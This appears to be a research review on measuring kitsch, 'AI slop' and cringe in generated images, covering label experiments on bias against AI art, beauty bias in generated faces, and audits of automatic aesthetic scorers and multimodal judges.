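A common explanation of kitsch's appeal is that people like what they can take in easily. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, propose that the more fluently someone processes an object, the more they like it. Symmetry, strong contrast between figure and background, repeated exposure and typical examples all make processing easier. Ease feels pleasant, and people attribute that feeling to the object. A picture of a kitten in a teacup is easy to process because viewers see at once what it shows and don't have to work out what it means.

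Ease adds to an image's appeal only when the subject is already appealing. Ortlieb and Carbon point out that ease can't be the whole explanation. Traffic signs are extremely easy to read, but few people find them heartwarming. With unpleasant subjects, ease may even make people dislike an image more.

Another difficulty is that people sometimes prefer images that are hard to take in. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, try to reconcile the conflicting studies by separating pleasure, which is an immediate reaction, from interest, which comes from thinking further about the image. Kitsch would do well on pleasure and badly on interest. If so, quick votes like those Rapidata collected through mobile apps should favour it. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to rate the same images after two seconds and again after a minute.

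People may also enjoy kitsch more than they admit. Ortlieb and Carbon describe an experiment in which people rated kitschy household objects and also took an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how people sort words and pictures. The objects scored better on the test than in the ratings. Ortlieb and Carbon suggest that people first react warmly ("How cute!") and then judge the objects more coldly ("How kitschy!"). The same gap could arise if people were embarrassed to admit that they like such objects.

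### Two meanings of "AI slop"

Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, collected 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop" between January 2023 and October 2025. They sorted them by what people were saying, and one post could count under several headings. These are some of the headings:

| What people wrote about | Posts and comments |
| --- | --- |
| Visible defects, such as merged bodies or misspelt signs | 108 |
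| Cruel or immoral scenes | 92 |
| Enjoying the content | 68 |
| Stories that made no sense | 63 |
| Feeds full of repetitive content | 43 |
| Machine origin | 35 |

People who use "slop" for images with visible defects, such as melted hands and garbled lettering, can disagree with people who use it for anything a machine made. Only the second group would call a flawless AI-generated poster slop. As image models make fewer mistakes, only the first group will use the word less. Some of the Reddit users reasoned like the second group when they approved of the message of an AI-generated picture about accepting trans children but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Such judgments depend on knowing or guessing where an image came from, so a label alone could change them.

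The enjoyment posts are further evidence that these words don't simply mean dislike. One person wrote, "This is the AI slop that I want." Others defended videos they liked by saying the videos weren't slop, as if the word could apply only to bad content.

Some people use "slop" to complain about repetition, but raters can't tell from one picture that a feed is full of similar ones. To study this sense of the word, researchers would have to show raters a page of images, perhaps 20 from one generator, and ask about the set.

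The counts don't show how common each meaning is among the public. Li and Banks searched only six forums, and one of them, r/aifails, probably attracted posts about visible mistakes. Many posts were about videos, and the collection ended over a year ago, when image models made more errors. One researcher did the initial sorting and the other reviewed it, so we don't know how often two people sorting independently would have agreed.

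Li and Banks propose a definition of slop that combines disputed reactions, flaws in the content and the platforms that spread it. This definition describes the debate well, but it is too broad for a single rating question. They also suggest that future studies vary one type of defect at a time to see which ones make people call an image slop, which would be more useful here.

### Cringe and vicarious embarrassment

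Psychologists usually connect cringe with embarrassment on someone else's behalf (vicarious embarrassment). Escoe, Martin and Salerno ran six studies for *That's So Cringeworthy!* (2025) and concluded that people cringe when a person, group or brand makes an awkward attempt to impress others and the observer sees no excuse for it. People also want to share cringeworthy things because it lets them feel superior.

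The person who causes the embarrassment may not feel any. In an experiment in *Your Flaws Are My Pain*, participants who read about people breaking social norms, either unknowingly or on purpose, reported more embarrassment than they attributed to those people. According to Mayer, Paulus and Krach (2021), in *A Psychological Perspective on Vicarious Embarrassment and Shame*, cringe humour combines embarrassment with amusement, so someone may seek out an image because it makes them cringe.

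If Escoe and colleagues are right, it is hard to rate a picture for cringe without knowing who was trying to impress whom. An AI-generated portrait of a manager as a medieval knight might be funny as a leaving present from colleagues but embarrassing as the manager's own profile picture. Raters who aren't told the situation will imagine different ones, much as they may imagine different uses for an image when asked which image is better.

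No validated scale for rating how cringeworthy an image is appears to exist. Jesus, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *THAT'S SO CRINGE*, found few formal studies of cringe at all. The scales that do exist measure related things:

- **A person's tendency.** *Validation and Correlates of The Vicarious Embarrassment Scale* (2014) presents a questionnaire on how readily someone feels embarrassed for strangers. It could help explain why one rater gives every image a high cringe score, but it can't say which image is worse. The 2014 paper linked the tendency to empathy, whereas a later test, *Vicarious Embarrassment Scale*, found no such link and tied it to cultural values.
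- **A reaction to one event.** For *When spectators feel ashamed* (2026), sports spectators rated five statements about other fans' bad behaviour, including "I felt awkward" and "I felt humiliated".

The second questionnaire is closer to what an image study needs because it concerns a reaction to something specific. Its Cronbach's alpha, calculated across statements rather than raters, was 0.88, which implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between pairs of statements. Each person therefore tended to answer the statements similarly, but alpha doesn't measure whether they would give the same answers a week later. The statements are also too strong for most pictures, since hardly anyone feels humiliated by a poster. In-Mind's *That's cringe!* argues that cringe shouldn't be equated with vicarious shame, because shame is usually severe and long-lasting.

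### How to build a scale

To measure tackiness in generated images, a team could first ask people what "kitsch" means to them, as Klinge and colleagues did. About 60 people could each name a few images they would call kitsch and explain why. Two researchers would sort the explanations independently and report how often they agreed. The answers may differ from those about stories, and the team would need to repeat this step in each language because ideas of kitsch vary even within Europe.

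The next step is to replace each word with separate questions, answered from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). None of them except the last should mention enjoyment, and the cringe question has to supply a situation:

| Meaning | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Kitsch as sentimentality | How sentimental is this image? |
| Kitsch as convention | How similar is this to images you have seen before? |
| Slop as defects | How noticeable are the mistakes in this image? |
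| Slop as machine origin | How confident are you that AI made this image? |
| Cringe | If a colleague posted this to impress people, how embarrassed would you feel for them? |
| Enjoyment | How much do you enjoy looking at this image? |

At the end, raters would also answer "How kitschy is this image?" with no definition given. The team could then check which of each rater's other answers correlate with their kitsch ratings. Anna might rate images as kitschier when she finds them more sentimental, while Ben might do so only when he enjoys them less.

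The same people would rate the same images again a week later. If their kitsch scores don't match, the word is too vague to measure even within one person. Mood could explain part of the mismatch. Ortlieb and Carbon cite preliminary evidence that people find decorative objects less kitschy after imagining a threat to their lives. The team should also ask people to define the word again, because someone whose definition has changed may look careless even though their taste and attention haven't changed.

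The repeated ratings also make it possible to test whether tackiness is just dislike. Suppose that a typical rater's tackiness and enjoyment scores have a correlation of −0.60 across images, and that the retest correlations are 0.70 for tackiness and 0.80 for enjoyment. Noise in both scores weakens the correlation between them. The standard correction divides by the square root of the product of the two retest correlations:

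−0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.80) = −0.80

On these figures, enjoyment would account for 64% of the stable differences in tackiness (0.80²), leaving over a third unexplained. If the first correlation had been −0.72, the corrected value would be −0.96, and the team might as well ask only about enjoyment.

Finally, the team could check whether the tackiness score predicts anything that the enjoyment score doesn't. They could find pairs of images that a rater enjoyed equally but scored differently for tackiness, and ask which one the rater would put on a dentist's website. If raters consistently avoid the tackier image, a company choosing pictures for that website would need both scores.

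## Experiments that change what raters know about an image

Some people call a picture slop just because AI made it, so changing a caption that says who made it might change their rating. Psychologists test this by randomising the caption. Suppose 100 people rate the same jazz poster, and software tells a random half that a human made it and the other half that AI did. The two halves should have similar tastes on average, so if their scores differ by more than chance would produce, the caption caused the difference.

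### One picture, two labels

Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, used 30 paintings that all came from ArtBreeder, a website that makes art with machine learning. For each participant, software labelled every painting "human-created" or "AI-created" at random, so each person rated about 15 under each label. The first study had 150 people and the second had 151, and both asked for ratings from 1 to 5. This is how much higher the paintings scored with the human label:

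| Question | Study 1 (Cohen's d) | Study 2 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much do you like it? | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| How beautiful is it? | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| How profound is it? | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| How much money is it worth? | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. The two columns therefore have different units, but in both, the penalty is much larger for ratings of worth than for ratings of liking.

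Even a quarter of a point could matter in a close contest. Given how much the ratings in the second study varied, a person would score a human-labelled painting above an equally good AI-labelled one about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. That corresponds to a lead of 45 to 50 Elo points, slightly more than the gap between first and fourth place on Arena's November board.

The penalty also varied between people. If individual penalties for liking follow a bell curve, the study's estimates imply that about a quarter of people liked paintings at least as much with the AI label. Beliefs about creativity may explain some of this variation. *Defending humankind* reports four label experiments with 1,708 people. In one of them, the whole penalty came from people who believed that creativity is uniquely human, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically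 valuable* (2023).

It makes sense that the label matters more for profundity and worth. Someone may find a painting profound because they think the artist meant something by it, and may pay more for handmade work, as they would for a handmade table. Neither response necessarily means they have misjudged the picture.

Participants in the second study also thought the human-labelled paintings had taken more effort and told more of a story. When Bellaiche and colleagues compared paintings with the same scores for effort, story and similar qualities, the AI label's penalty on liking mostly disappeared or reversed. The AI label lowers the effort people see in a painting, so an AI-labelled painting that still gets a 4 for effort probably looks more impressive than a human-labelled one with the same score. The reversal therefore doesn't show that people prefer AI art.

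A weakness of this design is that participants could easily work out its purpose, because they saw both labels and had to confirm each painting's label after viewing it. Some may have rated AI art lower because they thought they were supposed to. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that earlier findings conflict partly because only some experiments had people compare the two kinds of art.

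Giving each person only one label makes an experiment's purpose less obvious. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes an experiment in which museum visitors saw AI-generated pictures of suffering people, such as miners and disaster survivors. Half the visitors thought a human artist called Jamie Kendricks had made the pictures, and the other half thought an AI program had. The second group reported less empathy for the people shown. However, the human label included a name, which may have increased empathy by itself. A fairer comparison would name the AI program too, or leave out the artist's name.

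### Whether the penalty has changed

De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many such experiments:

| What people judged | Studies | Results combined | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual qualities such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Small |
| Liking, beauty and emotion | 27 | 94 | Small |
| Meaning, skill and creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate |

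The pattern matches the one in Bellaiche's studies, although the averages may include those studies. The results varied more than chance would explain, and de Rooij doubts that the penalty is a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

These figures don't show whether the penalty has grown or shrunk. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* that the analysis covered experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024 and found a weaker penalty among younger people. De Rooij suggests that hostility to AI art may fade, as hostility to photography did. But a difference between age groups at one time doesn't establish a trend, because young people may keep their views as they age or come to share their parents'.

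The largest recent set of label experiments concerns writing. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers enjoyed a text less if they believed AI was involved, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced this penalty, including presenting the work as a collaboration. The experiments don't show whether the penalty has changed since June 2024.

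Researchers could measure a trend by repeating the same experiment every year. The paintings and questions from Bellaiche's study are public, so this would be cheap, but the samples would have to be larger. If the AI label now lowered liking ratings by half as much as in 2023, a repeat with 150 people would detect the change only about half the time.

### When nobody says who made the picture

People can prefer AI-generated pictures and still rate a picture lower when told it is AI-generated. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) separates these two effects in an experiment in which 817 American adults rated professional-looking headshots. Some headshots were AI-generated and others were photographs of the same people, and the researchers separately varied whether they described a picture as AI-generated. Participants rated the AI-generated headshots higher for quality, but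 telling them that a picture was AI-generated lowered its score.

The best-known comparison without labels is a 2024 survey by the blogger Scott Alexander. About 11,000 of his readers judged whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures, and most then named a favourite. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports that the median reader got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the ten most popular pictures, including the top two, were AI-generated.

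Alexander concluded that most people slightly preferred AI art, but the top ten is weak evidence for this. AI made 26 of the 50 pictures, so ten chosen at random would include six or more AI pictures about 42% of the time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the responses of the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged its origin. AI pictures made up 55.6% of the favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures these people judged, so they leaned slightly towards AI pictures. The overall winner, an AI-generated riverside café in an Impressionist style, was the favourite of 7% of them.

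Alexander also wrote that many people who thought they hated AI art preferred it. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite. That is a high percentage for people who say they loathe AI art, but slightly more than 47% of the pictures were AI-generated, so as a group they didn't prefer AI art.

Alexander concedes that his choice of pictures makes the test unrepresentative. He picked prestigious human works and threw out AI submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands. He also avoided human pictures with obvious giveaways, such as readable text, and AI pictures in the "house style" of OpenAI's DALL-E. Two hobbyists, Jack Galler and Ryan Wise, made 17 of the 26 AI pictures, so the result partly reflects their skill at prompting and selecting images.

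The mix of styles also affected the ranking. Most of the best-liked AI pictures were Impressionist, while the only human Impressionist painting, a Gauguin, was unpopular. Without the Impressionist pictures, human artists took the top two places and six of the top ten. The readers followed a particular blog and chose to take a test about AI art, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people.

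The journalist Max Read makes similar objections in his newsletter, Read Max, and adds that a small picture on a screen is a poor substitute for a painting. Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, one of the 50, measures about 12 by 16 feet in the Louvre. But Read accepts that people liked the AI pictures. He calls one of them, the riverside café, "art for a dentist's office", and argues that such pictures are almost unavoidably kitsch because developers design image models to please, and people love kitsch.

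This is a plausible explanation of the café's success, and the short-story experiment also found that people often enjoy what they call kitsch. But Read also says that people prefer kitsch to art "by definition", which no survey could disprove. To test his explanation, researchers could ask one group to rate how sentimental and conventional each of the 50 pictures is, then check whether those ratings predict another group's favourites.

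People also preferred AI pictures in an experiment with an earlier model, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from 2022. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with AI pictures in similar styles. One group of 127 people chose the picture they liked more in each pair, without knowing that AI had made any of them. They chose the AI picture more often than chance (d = 0.48). Another 137 people tried to identify the AI picture and also did better than chance (d = 0.31). The pictures were only 200 pixels wide and the researchers left out the artists' famous works, so the result doesn't show that people prefer DALL-E 2's pictures to these artists' best paintings.

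The more easily the second group spotted the AI picture in a pair, the more the first group tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.42). Something visible seems to have made these pictures both appealing and recognisable. Adjusting for brightness and contrast left the correlation unchanged, so those alone don't explain it. If the first group had mostly been guessing which pictures were AI-generated and marking them down, the correlation should have been negative.

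### Attractive faces and the people seen after them

People also rate generated faces as more attractive than photographed ones. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues asked 27 image generators for people in ordinary jobs, such as a nurse or a cook, without mentioning looks. In October 2026 they reported ratings from 550 American adults, who scored 1,374 generated and photographed faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

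Three programs that score facial attractiveness gave the highest average scores to faces generated from prompts for White people and the lowest to faces generated from prompts for Nigerians. The programs may be biased towards White faces, but the gap between their scores for Black and White people was smaller in photographs than in generated images.

The researchers then tested whether seeing attractive generated faces changes how people judge real ones. They asked 570 people to assess applicants for a customer service job. Everyone saw the same twelve applicants with real photographs, mixed in with eight others. Depending on the group, those eight had unedited photographs, lightly retouched photographs or AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. The table shows how people judged the twelve applicants whom everyone saw, with differences in points on a 1–7 scale:

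| Faces of the other eight | Twelve applicants: would interview | Hireability | Trustworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited photographs | 77.4% | – | – |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| AI-generated | 72.5% | −0.15 | −0.17 |

Real applicants did worse when people had also seen the generated faces. The effects on hireability and interviews were only just statistically significant, and the experiment doesn't show whether they arose because the faces were AI-generated or because they were attractive. The generated faces had averaged 5.75 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for the unedited photographs, and the retouching was slight. A fourth group that saw photographs of equally attractive real people would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers chose the generated faces for their looks, so more typical ones might have a smaller effect.

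Studies that mix generated and real images could have the same problem. If the photographs in the attractiveness study looked plainer beside generated faces, the gap in their ratings would be larger than if separate groups had rated each kind. A researcher could check this by having one group rate only photographs.

The raters in the attractiveness study found the generated faces more attractive, even though many could probably tell which ones were generated. They didn't see labels, but after scoring the faces, they looked at them again and tried to identify the AI-generated ones. They were right about 79% of the time for the eight generated faces and eight photographs later used in the hiring experiment.

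### When raters guess the origin

People guess who made a picture even when it has no label, and their guesses are related to how much they like it. In Alexander's survey, 76.6% of people thought a human had made their favourite picture, compared with 54.6% of other people judging the same pictures. Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, and still found a gap of 22.1 percentage points. The gap was about the same for AI-generated and human-made favourites. It was also as large among people who said they had seen none of the pictures before, so recognising famous paintings doesn't explain it.

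People may like a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may think a human made it because they like it. Some quality of the picture, such as seeming deliberate, could also lead to both judgements. The survey can't separate these explanations, and respondents chose a favourite only after judging every picture's origin.

Chen and colleagues found the same link in a poetry experiment that asked readers to rate each poem before saying who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written it. They could still have formed a suspicion before giving a rating. Poems that readers believed to be human scored 0.89 points higher than those they believed to be AI-written. Telling other readers that the poems were by a named poet rather than an AI program raised scores by a similar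 0.81 points.

If a guess affects ratings as strongly as a label does, we can estimate how much of the label penalty remains in a comparison without labels. It is the share of AI-generated images that people take for AI, minus the share of human-made images or photographs that they take for AI:

| | AI images judged AI | Other images judged AI | Label penalty that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
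| Alexander's 50 pictures | 58% | 37% | 21% |
| Faces from the hiring experiment | 79% | 22% | 57% |

These figures are probably too high for most studies. A hunch should affect ratings less than a definite statement, and people may not think about AI unless somebody mentions it. If people can't tell the two kinds of image apart, their guesses lower both scores equally, so the comparison is fair.

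Leaderboards mostly avoid this problem. Visitors to Arena know that AI made both images, so any dislike of AI applies to both. That dislike could still affect the ranking if one model's images look more obviously AI-generated than another's and voters choose them less often as a result.

Researchers can't solve the problem by excluding everyone who guesses "AI". Suppose half of all raters like a picture, and liking it makes them more likely to think a human made it, as Chen and colleagues suggest. If 77% of those who like it and 55% of the others guess "human", then 58% of the raters who remain after the exclusion like the picture. The exclusion makes the picture look more popular than it is, even though nobody's guess changed how much they liked it.

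A better design would show each picture to three randomly assigned groups, one without a label, one with the label "human-made" and one with the label "AI-made". The unlabelled group would guess the origin only after rating all the pictures. Suppose a picture averages 3.6 with the human label and 3.2 with the AI label, and half the unlabelled group guesses "AI". If guesses affect ratings the same way labels do, the unlabelled average should be about 3.4. An average near 3.6 would suggest that people had assumed a human made the picture, or hadn't thought about its origin until someone asked.

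Which ratings to use depends on what viewers will know about an image's origin. A company choosing training images for their looks needs ratings of unlabelled images, preferably from people who can't tell which ones are AI-generated. If it plans to publish a picture with an AI label, ratings from people who were told AI made the picture are a better guide, because they measure how people respond to the picture and its origin together.

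## Tests of automatic aesthetic scorers

Nobody can ask people to rate every image in a collection of a billion, so developers use programs that predict the ratings. There are three main kinds:

| Scorer | Reads the prompt? | Learned from | Gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic predictor, such as LAION's | No | Average ratings of single images | A score |
| Reward model, such as PickScore or HPSv3 | Yes | Choices between two images | A score for that prompt |
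| Multimodal judge, such as GPT-5.5 | Yes, if shown it | Text and images of all kinds | A choice, a score or a written critique |

### How a program turns a picture into a score

LAION's predictor uses CLIP, an existing program that turns images and texts into long lists of numbers, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. A small network multiplies each number in an image's list by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that the totals come close to people's ratings.

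Suppose CLIP produced only three numbers for an image, and they tracked brightness (0.8), sharpness (0.5) and how much it looked like a landscape (0.9). With weights of 2, 1 and 3 and a starting value of 2, the image would score 2 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 2.7 = 6.8. Blurring it until sharpness fell to 0.1 would lower the score by 0.4. A weighted sum penalizes blur equally in a passport photograph and in a picture of a sprinter, unless one of CLIP's numbers already captures the combination of blur and subject.

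Reward models take the prompt into account too. According to *What Makes a Good Generated Image*, the makers of PickScore and ImageReward started from CLIP and a similar program called BLIP, then trained them further on people's choices between images. In a common version of this training, the program scores both images and converts the gap into a probability:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

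If image A scores 2 and image B scores 1, the program predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. When the rater chooses B, training moves the two scores closer together. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with e^score as the strength, so the score reflects how many people would choose an image, not how much they like it.

A multimodal judge needs no training on ratings. A researcher shows it the prompt and two images and asks which is better, or which has the better colours. But the answer can depend on the wording of the question and the order of the images.

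### Which pictures score high

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* tested LAION's predictor on three collections:

- LAION-Aesthetics, about 1.2 billion web images with English captions that the predictor had already scored at 4.5 or more
- 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York
- 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, mostly from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s

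The researchers looked mainly at which images scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for "high quality" in computer vision research. In LAION-Aesthetics, about one image in 1,900 reached that score.

Filtering at a score of 6.5 changed where the images came from. The 25 most common websites supplied 36% of the images in LAION-Aesthetics but 52% of those that passed the filter. Online shops and stock photo agencies gave way to sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px.

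It also changed how often the captions mentioned different groups. Images whose captions mentioned women passed more often than chance would predict, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. Images with captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were also more likely to pass than those mentioning Jews or Muslims. Of the remaining captions, 15,706 contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" or "gays", and none contained "non-binary".

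These are counts of words, so a search for "white" also finds white dresses and white walls. Images with captions that mention women may be studio portraits more often, so the counts don't show that the predictor would give a lower score to a man photographed in the same pose and light. Scoring pairs of images that differ only in the person's sex would test that directly.

The results for paintings don't depend on captions:

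| WikiArt works | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **By subject** | | |
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscapes | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Nudes | 5.45 | 0.2% |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0% |
| **By style** | | |
| Realism | 5.87 | 5.9% |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Pop art | 5.05 | 0.1% |

Nearly all the works by Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city scenes, passed (376 of 384). Only one of Picasso's 762 works passed, and none of Dalí's 479 did. If WikiArt files all of Cortès's and Blanchard's paintings under cityscapes, they account for most of the cityscapes that passed. Without them, 3.9% of cityscapes would have passed, about the same percentage as for landscapes.

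The paper argues that the predictor reproduces a "male gaze", in which pictures of women exist to please a heterosexual male viewer. The caption counts fit this reading, but the results for nudes don't fit it well, because only 3 of 1,923 passed even though most of them presumably show women.

Of the Metropolitan Museum's images, 177 passed, including 72 of oil paintings and 60 of Japanese woodblock prints. Works by Hokusai and Hiroshige accounted for 55 of the 177. None of the 6,191 images of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached even a score of 6.

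The paper calls this an "imperial gaze", but also notes that the predictor scores flat, figurative art higher than objects. That difference may explain much of the gap. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, and only 12 of 37,709 images reached 6. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare the same kind of art across cultures, such as Persian and European miniature paintings. Whatever explains the gap, a developer who filters at 6.5 loses nearly all of this art.

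### Where the predictor's taste came from

The researchers also traced how LAION built the predictor, using its code, data, announcements and an explanatory video. Three groups of people had supplied the ratings:

| Source | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photo competition site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
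| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

Photographs from the competition site make up 60% of the images, which may be why realistic pictures score high. In the other two sources, an image's score usually came from one person's rating. According to the documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, its volunteers were mostly Western and their taste leaned towards fantasy and science.

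The three sources also measured different things. The enthusiasts rated images on their own merits, while the photographers judged how good a picture was for a competition theme. Photographs in competitions on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor isn't given the theme, so it could have learned to score frightening pictures lower.

Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, built the predictor alone. In the video, he explains that he chose its design "just from visual inspection" and used his own taste to decide how to combine the datasets. He also asked for volunteers to improve it, but by January 2026 LAION hadn't released a successor.

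This history fits the audit's results but doesn't establish which part of it caused them. CLIP's numbers could also lead to higher scores for some subjects, whoever supplied the ratings. Retraining the same small network on ratings from other groups and repeating the audit would help to separate the raters' effect from CLIP's.

### When the prompt asks for an unattractive image

A predictor that scores images without using the prompt can't take into account that an artist wanted a blurred or gloomy picture. Reward models do use the prompt, so Guo and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference. They took 300 captions of everyday scenes and used a language model to rewrite each one to ask for two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image models then generated one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

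A large multimodal model then decided which of the two pictures better matched the rewritten prompt. Its decisions agreed well with human ratings (a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.80). Finally, each scorer received the rewritten prompt and both pictures. This is how often it gave the better match the higher score:

| Scorer | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% |
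| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which only measure how well a picture matches a text, did best, so the prompts can't have been too difficult for small models. Training on preferences seems to have made the other scorers give higher scores to attractive pictures even when the prompt specified something else. The size of this effect varied widely, and PickScore still got most pairs right.

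A weakness of the test is that a program that always chose the uglier picture would have done very well, since the published figures imply that the unattractive picture was the right answer in about nine out of ten pairs or more. A second experiment, on emotions, is better controlled. Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, trying to keep everything else the same. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

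HPSv3 also gave low scores to deliberately rough photographs. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs from AVA with intentional blur, grain and similar effects, and used AI to generate a clean picture of the same content for each. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15. Part of this gap may come from a preference for AI-generated images over photographs, and adding clean photographs to the comparison would show how much.

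Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while AI-generated images that score well typically get 10 to 15. Other paintings also scored low, with about 10,000 of them averaging 5.86. That average would have put human art tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators in August 2025.

### How image generators handled the same prompts

Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to check whether the image models had followed the instruction to make something unattractive. The table shows the average scores for both sets of pictures. HPSv3 compared every picture with the original caption here, so a low score in the last column means the model followed the instruction.

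| Image model | Original caption | Unattractive version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, trained with PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 |

All six models scored about the same on ordinary captions, but they differed greatly when asked for something unattractive. DanceFlux is a version of Flux Dev trained to score well on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the prompts, its "unattractive" picture matched the request no better than its ordinary one. It also struggled to draw angry, frightened or sad faces, though it drew happy ones well.

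Nano Banana, a commercial model from Google, followed the instructions and still produced attractive pictures on request. Developers evidently don't have to give up attractive defaults to make a model follow unusual requests.

### Whether a scorer of general appeal should judge art

One could reply that nobody built these scorers to judge art. HPSv3 predicts which image most people would choose, and most people might well choose a polished landscape over *The Scream* for their wall. Guo and colleagues accept that the scorers do what their makers intended, but object to that goal.

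The reply is convincing for *The Scream*, because a low score for the painting is a mistake only if someone reads it as a judgment of artistic value. The reply also explains some of the other results. Raters for HPD v2 were instructed to put looks ahead of fit to the prompt, so a program trained on their choices should do the same.

An aesthetic score is less convincing as a test of whether an image model did what a user asked. If the user requested a grainy photograph of an angry man, the general popularity of smiling faces is irrelevant. BLIP and CLIP did well at measuring fit to the prompt, so developers could measure it separately from appeal and give appeal less weight when the prompt specifies a look.

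### Nine scorers against a panel of designers

Scorers meant to measure general appeal should at least do well on ordinary commercial work. Zhu and colleagues tested nine of them on pairs of posters, logos and flyers that their five designers had compared. For each pair, they checked whether the scorer chose the image that most of the designers preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and one designer would match the others about 60% of the time.

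The nine programs' scores ranged from 49.9% for LAION's predictor to 54.3% for HPSv2.1. With 4,320 pairs, each score has a margin of error of at least 1.5 points, so HPSv2.1 beat guessing, but only slightly.

Agreement with the designers varied by question, which the averages hide. HPSv2.1 matched them 59.0% of the time on mood and tone. LAION's predictor matched them 54.7% of the time on visual hierarchy but 41.1% on whether the requested text was correct. The predictor doesn't take the request as input, but that alone would put it near 50%. It may have given higher scores to pictures with less text or softer lettering, which could look pleasant even with many of the requested words missing.

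The other six programs were multimodal judges, which saw each pair twice with the images swapped. Choosing the image on the same side both times counted as half a correct answer. These are the results for five of them:

| Judge | Chose the same side both times | Correct when it chose the same image | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 86.8% | 65.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
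| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.9% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.9% | 54.6% | 52.8% |

For Qwen3-VL-4B, the overall figure is 0.775 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.63 = 0.53. Kimi-VL-A3B mostly chose by position, so it is nearly useless as a judge. But a judge that chose at random would also pick the same side twice on half the pairs, so the figures of about 45% for the two largest models could come from random choice as much as from a preference for one side.

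Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judges with more position bias perceived the images better when they did choose the same image in both orders. A simpler explanation is that these judges were consistent mainly on easier pairs. Kimi-VL-A3B chose the same image in both orders on only 13% of pairs, probably the easiest ones, while Gemma-3-27B did so on 56%, which must include many harder pairs. Comparing the judges on the same pairs would show whether any of them perceives the images better.

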